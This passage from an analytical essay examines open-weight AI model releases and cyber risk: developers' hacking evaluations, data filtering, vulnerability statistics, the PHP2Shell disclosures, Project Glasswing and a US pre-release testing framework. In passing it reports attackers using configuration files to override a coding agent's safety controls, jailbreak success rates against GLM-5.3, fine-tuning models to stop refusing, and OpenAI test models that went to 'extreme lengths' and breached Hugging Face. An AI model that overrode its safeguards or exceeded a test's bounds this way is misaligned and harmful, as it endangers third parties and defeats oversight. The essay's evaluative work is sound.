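They did not make the same comparison for hacking, where o3 was the only baseline. In CAISI's tests later that year, gpt-oss beat every Chinese open model in the comparison on Cybench. So gpt-oss may well have raised the level of openly available hacking ability, at least for puzzles of that kind. OpenAI could still have defended the release by arguing that the absolute level was low.

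Three outside reviewers examined the method: the evaluation organisation METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them a draft, a one-hour session with its researchers and unpublished details of the training data. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It published its reasons for rejecting the other three. SecureBio also ran biology tests, but the model card does not report that anyone outside OpenAI ran the hacking tests.

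The phrase "worst case" also overstates what the experiment could show. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their hacking practice set was small and contained no newly discovered flaws in real software, and that they gave the model only basic tools. A patient attacker might have done better. The experiment is still much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, because OpenAI had tried hard to make the model look dangerous.

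### When the bar is another model

OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with other models, and such comparisons can quickly go out of date. Being weaker than o3 was reassuring only because o3 was below the High level. Today's best closed models can break into a simulated network that specialists had reviewed for security, so being weaker than those models is little evidence that an open model is safe to release. A rule that allowed any open model weaker than the best closed one would allow increasingly dangerous releases, with the limit rising every few months.

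SecureBio compared the altered gpt-oss with R1-0528, the most capable open model available at the time, and found that gpt-oss generally did better on biology. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art, although gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

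This is how a marginal-risk test is meant to work, but a series of releases could still bring open models to the High level or beyond without any single large jump. Wallace and colleagues recognised this and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

A fixed limit, like the one the *International AI Safety Report* proposes, avoids this drift, but it may stop a developer from publishing a model even when an equally capable one is already available. OpenAI came close to combining the two approaches for biology. It set a High level that no comparison could raise and applied a marginal-risk test to models below it.

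### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking before releasing it. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that during training, the company noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as the later stages of training grew. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice problems. For the open release, it removed security-related data from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

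Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The company's in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's protections switched on. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 85.7%.

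The unfiltered version gained 57 points on Kimi K3, and filtering removed fewer than ten of them. The released model could still do about nine tenths of what the unfiltered one could.

Even that modest effect is uncertain, because the test appears to be very small. All four scores match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 18 and 7 solved. Among test sizes up to 200 tasks, only multiples of 21 fit all four scores. If there were 21 tasks, removing the data reduced the number solved by two, which could easily be chance. The test could also understate the effect, because a model that solves 90% of the tasks has little room to score higher. A harder test might have separated the two versions more clearly.

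Moonshot has not published the test, so nobody outside the company can check these figures or relate them to other results. Kimi K3 achieved code execution in 33.3% of Moonshot's tasks, whereas its 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests consisted entirely of partial credit. Moonshot's tasks must therefore be easier for the model, perhaps partly because of the hints, and K3.1 Pro's 81% on them doesn't mean that it could take over most browsers.

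### Why the removal achieved so little

One possible reason is that Moonshot started filtering late. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, so Moonshot could filter only the data it added. Anything Kimi K3 had already learned about security stayed in the weights.

The scores suggest another reason. The released model still solved 81% of the tasks, 48 points more than Kimi K3, even though the security data had been removed from its additional training. If the removal was thorough, most of the improvement came from general training in coding and long tasks. An exploit is a program, so a model that gets better at understanding and debugging large programs will probably get better at writing exploits too. Developers can delete texts about hacking, but they are unlikely to give up coding ability, because it is what many of their customers mainly pay for.

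OpenAI had a similar result with biology data. It roughly halved the text in several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data is a mild filter, though, and stricter filters have worked better in biology.

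A user with the weights could also train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. The unfiltered version gives a rough idea of what that user might gain, so it can partly substitute for OpenAI's worst-case test. Maier notes that Moonshot had not set out to train a hacking model. Someone who did could go further, so the unfiltered version probably underestimates the worst case.

### What outside testing says about the effect

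AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released, performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks, which limits how much the filtering can have achieved. But AISI's published comparison does not include the unfiltered version, so it doesn't measure the filtering's effect. AISI's ranges also mostly test whether a model can work its way through a company network, while Moonshot's figures are about writing exploits. The filtering may have substantially weakened exploit writing in a way AISI's tests were not designed to show. To find out, Moonshot would have to let an outside institute run both versions on the same demanding test, such as ExploitBench.

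Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with an open release. It argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, but did not claim to have made the model harmless. It also argued that capability should spread gradually, and that open access helps defenders such as teams auditing old code that rarely gets a security review.

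On Moonshot's own test, the removal kept the model from setting a new record for open weights. The unfiltered version scored above DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and the released version scored below it. If the test has 21 tasks, each difference is a single task.

Mythos 5 was more than four months old when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, so the release met Moonshot's three-month rule. But the comparison is less reassuring because Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, as Martin notes. An attacker whom Anthropic would have turned away had never had access to a comparable closed model. Like any relative standard, Moonshot's rule will also permit more dangerous open models as closed ones improve.

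### Reflection's rating for Beam

Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses the model under the Open Safety Framework and rates its risk for cyber offence as "Limited". The rating means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand the threat landscape "relative to comparable open-weight models".

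The main published evidence comes from 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular. Forty of them each test a single skill, and the other ten come from CyScenarioBench, the company's test of long attacks. Irregular does not release the challenges, so Beam could not have learned the answers in training, and a platform checks each solution automatically. Reflection ran these tests itself, so it chose the software tools and instructions given to the model. Reflection also lists a separate, independent cyber evaluation by Irregular among its checks before release.

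Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert challenge. The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50 overall. Reflection describes Beam as reliable on routine exploitation. That is generous, because Beam failed five easy challenges, while most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy ones. On the 14 hard challenges, though, Beam solved the second-highest number of any model. This odd pattern suggests that something other than hacking skill lowered its score on the easy ones.

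Reflection AI acknowledges that it ran Beam with its own software, which it had not tuned for security work, and that better software could raise the score materially. It argues that its overall picture would still hold because Beam's results fall so sharply on harder challenges. That may be true, but OpenAI tested the equivalent claim about gpt-oss by trying several ways to raise the score. Reflection's account of its hacking tests describes no comparable effort and no version of Beam fine-tuned for attack.

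The report gives much more space to refusals. On Reflection's own test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests about hacking, compared with 67.0% for Kimi K3 and 65.2% for GLM-5.3. These rates are useful to a company that plans to run Beam unchanged, but they are little help in judging what an attacker could do after altering the model. Wallace and colleagues had raised this objection the year before.

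Reflection also reports keeping exploit collections, malware source code and similar material out of the training data. But its description of filtering for the first stage of training covers duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. Without a comparison like Moonshot's, the effect of the exclusion is unknown, though Moonshot's figures give reason to expect a small one.

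### What "Limited" would have meant a year earlier

Reflection's rating is probably correct about marginal risk. Beam did better than every other Western open model in the hacking tests but worse than the leading open models, and attackers have no reason to care which country a model comes from. Publishing Beam therefore gave them little they could not already download.

At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, according to Irregular. Reflection says that the benchmark's challenges "remained mostly unsolved" in its own tests, which implies that Beam solved at least one. If so, releasing a model like Beam at the end of 2025 would arguably have been a material expansion of the threat under the same definition. In November 2026 it counts as Limited because other developers had already published stronger models.

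The scheme's "Critical" rating does not set a fixed limit on risk either. It applies only if a model contributes decisively to severe harm that would have been impossible with a released open model, or with a frontier model that lacks robust safeguards. A developer could therefore avoid the rating for any model, however dangerous, by pointing to an equally dangerous one that is already public.

Reflection's risk rating also took into account the benefit of open release to defenders. That benefit is a legitimate reason to publish, but including it in the rating means that a reader who sees "Limited" cannot tell how much of the judgement is based on what the model can do and how much on the benefit Reflection expects. It would be clearer to state the risk and then argue that the benefits outweigh it.

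### Comparing the release documents

The table compares what the three developers reported about hacking.

| Model | Who tested | What they tested | Worst-case use | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | OpenAI, with outside reviewers of the method | Competition challenges and five simulated networks | Yes, with a version fine-tuned for hacking | Scores, limitations and the reviewers' recommendations |
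| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Moonshot | Exploits for recently disclosed flaws | In part, through the unfiltered version | Scores with and without the data removal, and reasons for release |
| Beam (November 2026) | Reflection, using Irregular's challenges, plus a separate evaluation by Irregular | 50 competition-style challenges, ten of them long attacks | None described for hacking | Results by difficulty, limitations and the definition of the rating |

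OpenAI's experiment remains the most thorough of the three, although gpt-oss was the least capable model. In August 2025, a developer could reasonably conclude that even a determined attacker would get little from an open model. The later models gave attackers far more ability to build on, so the case for worst-case testing was stronger by the time Moonshot and Reflection published them.

Cost may be part of the explanation. OpenAI used its own staff and training system to simulate an attacker with a budget of more than a million dollars. The expense would be small beside the cost of training a frontier model, but the work also requires people who know how to train models and attack networks, at a time when the company is trying to ship.

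Rivals' tests can fill some gaps in what a developer reports about its own model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test and refused or redirected 77.4% of the harmful hacking requests in Reflection's refusal test. A competitor has no motive to flatter a rival's model, but it may have a motive to make its own look safer by comparison. Moonshot's figure for V4.1 Flash made its own Kimi K3.1 Pro look safer.

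Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to report the same comparison as Moonshot, between training with and without hacking data. This would show whether removing the data works better when a developer does it from the start of training. They should also state how many tasks the test contains, which would take no extra work and would help readers judge whether a difference of 9.5 points could be due to chance.

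## What attacks and vulnerability records show

A developer's tests can only estimate what attackers will do with a model once its weights are public. By late 2026, open-weight models that can write working exploits had been available for months, so there is now some evidence from real use to compare with those estimates. Attackers do use open models, but the published cases don't establish how much of the damage depended on having the weights. The reasons for this also make it hard to be reassured by the small number of clear cases.

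### Which models attackers have used

The best-documented cases involve closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers in the last quarter of 2025 using AI to speed up scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) adds that some malware, while running, queried Google's closed model Gemini and received source code for particular tasks. Anthropic has matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. In one attack, the attackers used an unremarkable number of techniques but had an AI agent coordinate the whole operation.

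The most prominent report about open models concerns Chinese state-linked groups. OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* summarises research by the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which found that these groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. TeamT5 says DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and are easy to customise, but it could not always tell which model a group had used. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an incident entry on the same activity, also names Claude Code and ChatGPT, so the case involves closed models as well as open ones.

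Even the DeepSeek part is weak evidence about the effect of publishing weights. DeepSeek also runs a hosted service, which hackers can use without downloading the model. The doubling is a before-and-after comparison, so some of it could come from extra staff or from researchers getting better at spotting attacks. If hackers in the same campaigns were already using Claude Code and ChatGPT, they might have managed much of the increase without any open model.

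Criminals are interested in running open models themselves, a topic that Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) covers in its review of criminal forums. But in the digest's attack cases, the choice of model mattered less than how attackers organised the work. They wrote instruction files that made an ordinary coding agent carry out attacks autonomously, and used configuration files to override its safety controls. Most forum users, by contrast, still typed unstructured requests.

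In many other cases, the model is unknown. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) says that China-aligned groups used generative AI to improve exploits and build malware in the first half of 2026, but the models could have had either published or closed weights. Check Point's *The Agentic Era Arrives* (2026) advises investigators to assume that AI played a part in malware development "even when invisible". That may be sensible advice, but the assumption doesn't help determine whether attackers used a model with published weights.

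### Why closed models dominate the record

A developer can match a suspicious account on its own service to a known attack, but it has no log of what people do with downloaded copies of its model. Investigators may still learn which model an attacker used if they happen to seize the attacker's computer, find the model's name in malware or get records from a hosting company.

The effect on the statistics can be large. Let p be the true proportion of AI-assisted attacks that use open models, and let d_o and d_c be the chances that someone identifies the model in an open and a closed case. The proportion of open models among the identified cases is then

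p·d_o / (p·d_o + (1 − p)·d_c)

As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all AI-assisted attacks use open models, and investigators identify the model in 20% of attacks that use closed models but only 2% of those that use open ones. Open models would make up only 9% of the identified cases. Nobody knows the real identification rates, so nobody can correct the record for this bias.

When Hugging Face first disclosed its July 2026 breach, it said it did not know whether the attacker's agents had used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI then came forward and, according to Axios, attributed the attack to a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for an internal test called ExploitGym, and they went to "extreme lengths" to get the test solution. If a criminal had done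 the same with a downloaded model, the kind of model used might well have remained unknown.

The incident therefore counts as harm from closed models under test. Supporters of open weights cite it because hosted models refused to help the defenders, who turned to GLM-5.2. But Hugging Face blamed the hosted models' safeguards and did not say that the models were too weak for the analysis. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for defenders, which should make OpenAI's models less likely to refuse such requests again.

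Attackers' choices may distort the record further. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on services where dedicated teams monitor and block them. If he is right, the closed-model cases mostly involve careless attackers, and the more careful ones use private copies of models, where nobody sees them. This is plausible, but it is a guess about people who have not been caught, and the record would look the same if there were very few of them.

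### Twice as many flaws

Attacks are so rarely linked to a named AI model that many people look for AI's influence in counts of software flaws instead. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, had gained more than 100,000 entries that year. That was already more than double the roughly 48,000 added in 2025. Forecasters quoted in *Google* (Greig, 2026) in late September had expected 96,000 for the whole year.

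Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws. The share was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) from VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks such attacks. If the share stays constant, the number of exploited flaws grows in proportion to the total. At 1.4%, a year with 50,000 recorded flaws has 700 exploited ones, and a year with 100,000 has 1,400. Defenders would face twice as many exploited flaws even though the average flaw was no more dangerous.

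That calculation assumes the same share in both years, but VulnCheck found that it had fallen to 1.4%, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025. In all of 2025, VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited. If the share stayed at 1.4% until mid-November, there were about 1,400 such flaws in 2026 by then, which is nearly 60% more than in 2025, a serious increase but well short of double.

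The counts published so far cover only part of the year. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) analysed VulnCheck's data and found that newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while recorded flaws rose by 45%. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) and the Google figures that Greig reports show faster growth.

| Source | Exploited flaws in 2026 | Comparison | Increase in monthly rate |
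|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 495, January to June | 884 in all of 2025 | 12% |
| Recorded Future | 215, January to June | 161, January to June 2025 | 34% |
| Google, as reported by Greig | 141, January to August | 127 in all of 2025 | 67% |

The totals differ so much that the three firms must be using different criteria. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's increase as almost 100%, presumably compared with the same months of 2025. All three firms agree that exploitation is growing, but their growth rates vary widely, which is a good reason not to base an argument about open weights on any one of these percentages.

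Attackers also seem to be getting faster by one measure, but not by two others. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. About 200 flaws had evidence of exploitation within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. The proportion that attackers had exploited by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

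### Why the counts do not single out open weights

An entry in VulnCheck's list records that someone exploited a flaw, but not whether the attacker used AI or which model they used. The count would be the same whether the attacker worked by hand, tricked a closed model with a plausible cover story, or ran a private copy of GLM-5.2.

The open models that now worry governments most cannot explain the rise in the first half of 2026, because almost all of it happened before attackers could download them. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 only in mid-June, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came later. Weaker open models were already available and may have contributed.

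Some of the growth comes from changes in who looks for flaws and who registers them. Garrity attributes the jump in exploited flaws that began in 2024 largely to security firms registering far more flaws in WordPress plug-ins, the add-ons for a popular website system. VulnCheck itself registered 34 of the 495 flaws in its half-year count. Flaws that defenders find with AI also enter the catalogue, whether or not an attacker would have noticed them. They raise the total and lower the exploited share, so a falling share doesn't mean attackers are doing less.

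Garrity also tracked 1,061 flaws whose discovery involved AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concludes that the evidence so far shows a real but modest effect, and that people have overhyped AI's role. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, so it has no obvious commercial reason to play down the danger. But exploitation often comes to light months or years later, and Garrity says it is too early to know whether it will catch up with the number of disclosures.

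According to Greig, Google's researchers found that the rise in 2026 came from attackers quickly turning known flaws into attacks, not from a surge in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them. The researchers think attackers may be using language models to compare a program before and after a patch and work out what the patch fixed. In one case, an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days.

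If that explanation is right, an open model some months behind the frontier may be good enough for this kind of attack, because a patch shows attackers roughly where the flaw is, which makes their task much easier than finding a new one. Withholding only the strongest models would then do little to stop these attacks, and every flaw that defenders find and fix gives attackers another patch to study.

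### The disclosures of October 2026

October 2026 brought a run of critical disclosures that some people called Black October. The most serious concerned PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Two flaws, marketed together as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first in August with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

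These were closed models, and defenders were using them. Calif said that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Two teams found the same flaws within weeks of each other, which suggests that an attacker with similar skill could have found them too. The software developer Drew Silcock writes in *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) that a 2024 audit had already noticed one of the two flaws, but the PHP Foundation had given it low priority because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

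The plan was to release the details and the patch together so that attackers would get no warning, but it failed. According to Silcock, the PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and the company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours too early. The European Union's cyber agency and Britain's NCSC advised organisations to take systems offline, and many did so before the patch was ready. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws by the time PHP released the patch on 21 October.

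Other products that depend on PHP were also exposed. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) describes attacks on the administration pages of Palo Alto Networks' security products. In the same month, The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reported a flaw with the maximum severity score in GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. The flaw affected self-managed copies going back twelve years. An attacker soon tried to exploit it against the project behind Alpine Linux, a version of the Linux operating system. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026), the project rebuilt its server and found that upgrading GitLab alone had not patched the underlying flaw, which was in the Ruby programming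 language.

The disclosures and the attacks that followed are not evidence that open weights caused the harm. Closed models helped to find the PHP flaws, people and companies mishandled the disclosure, and the published accounts don't establish what the attackers used. Silcock, who says he is no security expert, thinks it is now reasonable to assume that attackers may have a full exploit as soon as a project announces a patch. Anyone with a capable open model could try to build such an exploit, but so could a paying customer of a closed service who described the work as defence.

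### Lambert's reassessment

The October disclosures led Nathan Lambert, a well-known supporter of open models, to reexamine his predictions. In April, he had argued in his newsletter Interconnects that a delay of 6 to 18 months before open developers reproduce a closed model's abilities was a "good balance" between safety and a healthy open ecosystem. A few weeks before the PHP flaws became public, he went further, writing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos that spring.

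He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made people fear Mythos, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He accepted that an open Mythos would have caused more security incidents, but thought it would have sped up an existing trend rather than suddenly raising risk. He also thought that people warning of unprecedented damage from the current open models had made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

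At the end of October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he now described as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had spoken in measured terms about a new period of instability, but still objected to some of the stronger language, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's warning that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". He continued to believe that open models help to balance attack and defence.

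So he changed his description of the harm more than his judgement about open weights, which seems about right given the evidence he had. The October flaws were a reason to expect more disruption from AI in general, but closed models had found the best-known examples, so it made little sense to blame open models in particular.

Lambert's original argument has a weakness that the reassessment doesn't fix. A month without visible harm is a short time when the median exploited flaw takes 80 days to show evidence of exploitation. And because privately run models leave no record with their developer, there would probably be little public evidence even if attackers were using GLM-5.3 a good deal. Lambert cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used the model to build a website that could copy files from a Firefox user's computer as soon as the user visited it. He takes this as a reminder that an attacker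 still has to get somebody to visit the site. He is right, but criminals have been good at persuading people to click on links for decades.

A prediction of "substantial harm" is too vague to check. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and others published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how terrorists may first use AI in a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It considers mistakes by developers, governments and those who distribute models, a group that includes the sites that host open weights. Its test is narrower than Lambert's, because a large rise in ordinary ransomware would not count as terrorism. Checking any prediction that such an attack will involve open weights also requires investigators to identify the model, which they could not do in many of the cases so far.

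### How defenders used their head start

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that its partners, who had access to Mythos Preview from April 2026, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models reached attackers. By 29 September, less than six months later, Anthropic considered that attackers had access to a comparable model, GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

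Finding flaws has proved easier than fixing them. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that the model had produced 23,019 findings at an early stage. By then, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Much widely used software has only a handful of maintainers, often volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down.

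By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on its public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be genuine. Anthropic or those firms had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. The patched flaws made up 12% of those reported, compared with 14% of the serious ones at the earlier stage. Maintainers had patched over eight times as many flaws as before, but the number still waiting for a patch had grown just as quickly.

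Anthropic also keeps a ledger that commits it to each finding without revealing the details, so outsiders can check later disclosures against it. VulnCheck (2026) counted 202 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 2,096 reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed, so about 9% of these had a confirmed fix. Anthropic had 26,153 findings in total at that point, so VulnCheck's count is older than the November dashboard.

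The ledger also listed 245 withdrawn findings, more than the number fixed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some of its totals fell in November because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates. Duplicates are a normal problem in bug hunting, but each one takes up maintainer time that could have gone to a repair.

These figures suggest that maintainers fix flaws more slowly than the formal models assume. Commey's baseline had defenders taking nearly five months on average to turn access into protection. If Anthropic's reports had arrived evenly between April and November and maintainers had worked at that speed, they would have patched nearly half of the reported flaws by the November update. The comparison is rough. It is unfair to the maintainers if most reports came late in the period, but it also counts a flaw as fixed once a patch exists, even though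 users still have to install it.

Garrity also reports that by July, Glasswing's findings had led to 126 published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited only one of those flaws. Perhaps defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, as Anthropic intended. Attackers may also have had easier targets, or the flaws may never have been much use to them. The thousands of unpatched flaws are a better test of the defenders' head start, because an attacker with GLM-5.3 can now search the same software for them.

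## Voluntary government testing and the exemption for open models

Anthropic decided for itself which defenders would get Mythos Preview first. Over the following months, the US government began to take part in such decisions through an officially voluntary testing scheme. The government has not published the scheme's rules, but according to people who attended or heard about the White House briefings, they exempt open-weight models.

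### From testing agreements to an executive order

CAISI was already testing models by agreement with their developers. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the government signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that developers regularly give CAISI versions of their models before release. CAISI's researchers then study the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous action.

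Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April led the White House to consider a more formal system. Roll Call (2026) reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, and quotes President Trump as not wanting to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days' access to new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the version Trump signed on 2 June asked for a month.

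### What the order asks of developers

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "trusted partners". The developer can also help officials choose these partners, who get the model before the public does. The order does not set how long the partners should have it before public release.

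The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design the framework and a set of classified tests. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as covered. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI by name.

Giving the NSA the leading role has drawbacks. The new tests cover only hacking, while CAISI's agreements also cover biology and autonomy. CAISI also publishes some of its findings, as it did for Kimi K3, whereas officials will share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A hospital's security team is unlikely to see those assessments. However, the order does not end CAISI's agreements, so both kinds of testing can continue.

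The order attaches no consequence to a bad result. A high score makes a model "covered", which only makes it eligible for the voluntary steps. A developer could let the government test a model for 30 days, learn that it can break into well-defended networks, and release it the next day without violating the order. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or publishing a model. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so officials must have added the exemption for open ones later, when they wrote the framework.

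The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. It may be as useful as the testing, because many of the flaws Project Glasswing found are still unpatched.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order does not classify the framework, but a White House official said this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it to everyone. Officials went through it with selected companies the next day.

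Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on those meetings, reports that during the 30-day review, the rules would limit employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to the public version as possible. Testing a nearly final version makes the results more accurate, but it leaves the developer little time to retrain a model that does alarmingly well.

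Supporters of both parties pressed for the framework to be published. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations had asked for it in a joint letter. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September, and two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said these revealed the framework only "very partly".

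In its next response, on 30 October, the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government argued, among other grounds, that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which treated the framework as unclassified. The government cited a draft of the executive order from May as the scheme's legal authority and withheld that too.

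The index shows that officials were using the scheme. It lists 28 messages in which they told AI laboratories which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The first dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was ready, and the last from 17 September. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office, which suggests that laboratories put forward their existing customers. If so, a large bank has a much better chance of early access than the volunteers who maintain the software it uses.

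### The exemption and the "state-of-the-art" trigger

According to Axios, the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that open models were exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The Wall Street Journal reported a narrower exemption, for open models made by American companies (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The difference probably has little practical effect, because the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu are unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA.

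The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The government could not recall the weights anyway, but it might try to stop American companies from hosting a model or building on it, so the clause gives those companies some reassurance.

Axios found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. Ramkumar's sources thought developers and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. They expected the term to cover the most powerful models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX. SpaceX owns xAI, which had agreed to CAISI's testing in May, so the new framework might leave out a company that had already volunteered. The criteria may be more precise than these accounts suggest, because the order provides for a classified threshold that officials can share with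 developers, but companies outside the process would still have to guess what that threshold is.

If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best current model, the threshold for review rises as models improve. In June the Commerce Department was worried enough about Claude Mythos 5 to restrict it. By December GPT-6.2 Astra was far ahead of Mythos 5 on AISI's hardest network, so a new closed model at Mythos 5's level might no longer need a review. The threshold in marginal-risk tests rises in the same way. A better trigger would be a fixed level of hacking ability, which the order would allow the NSA to set.

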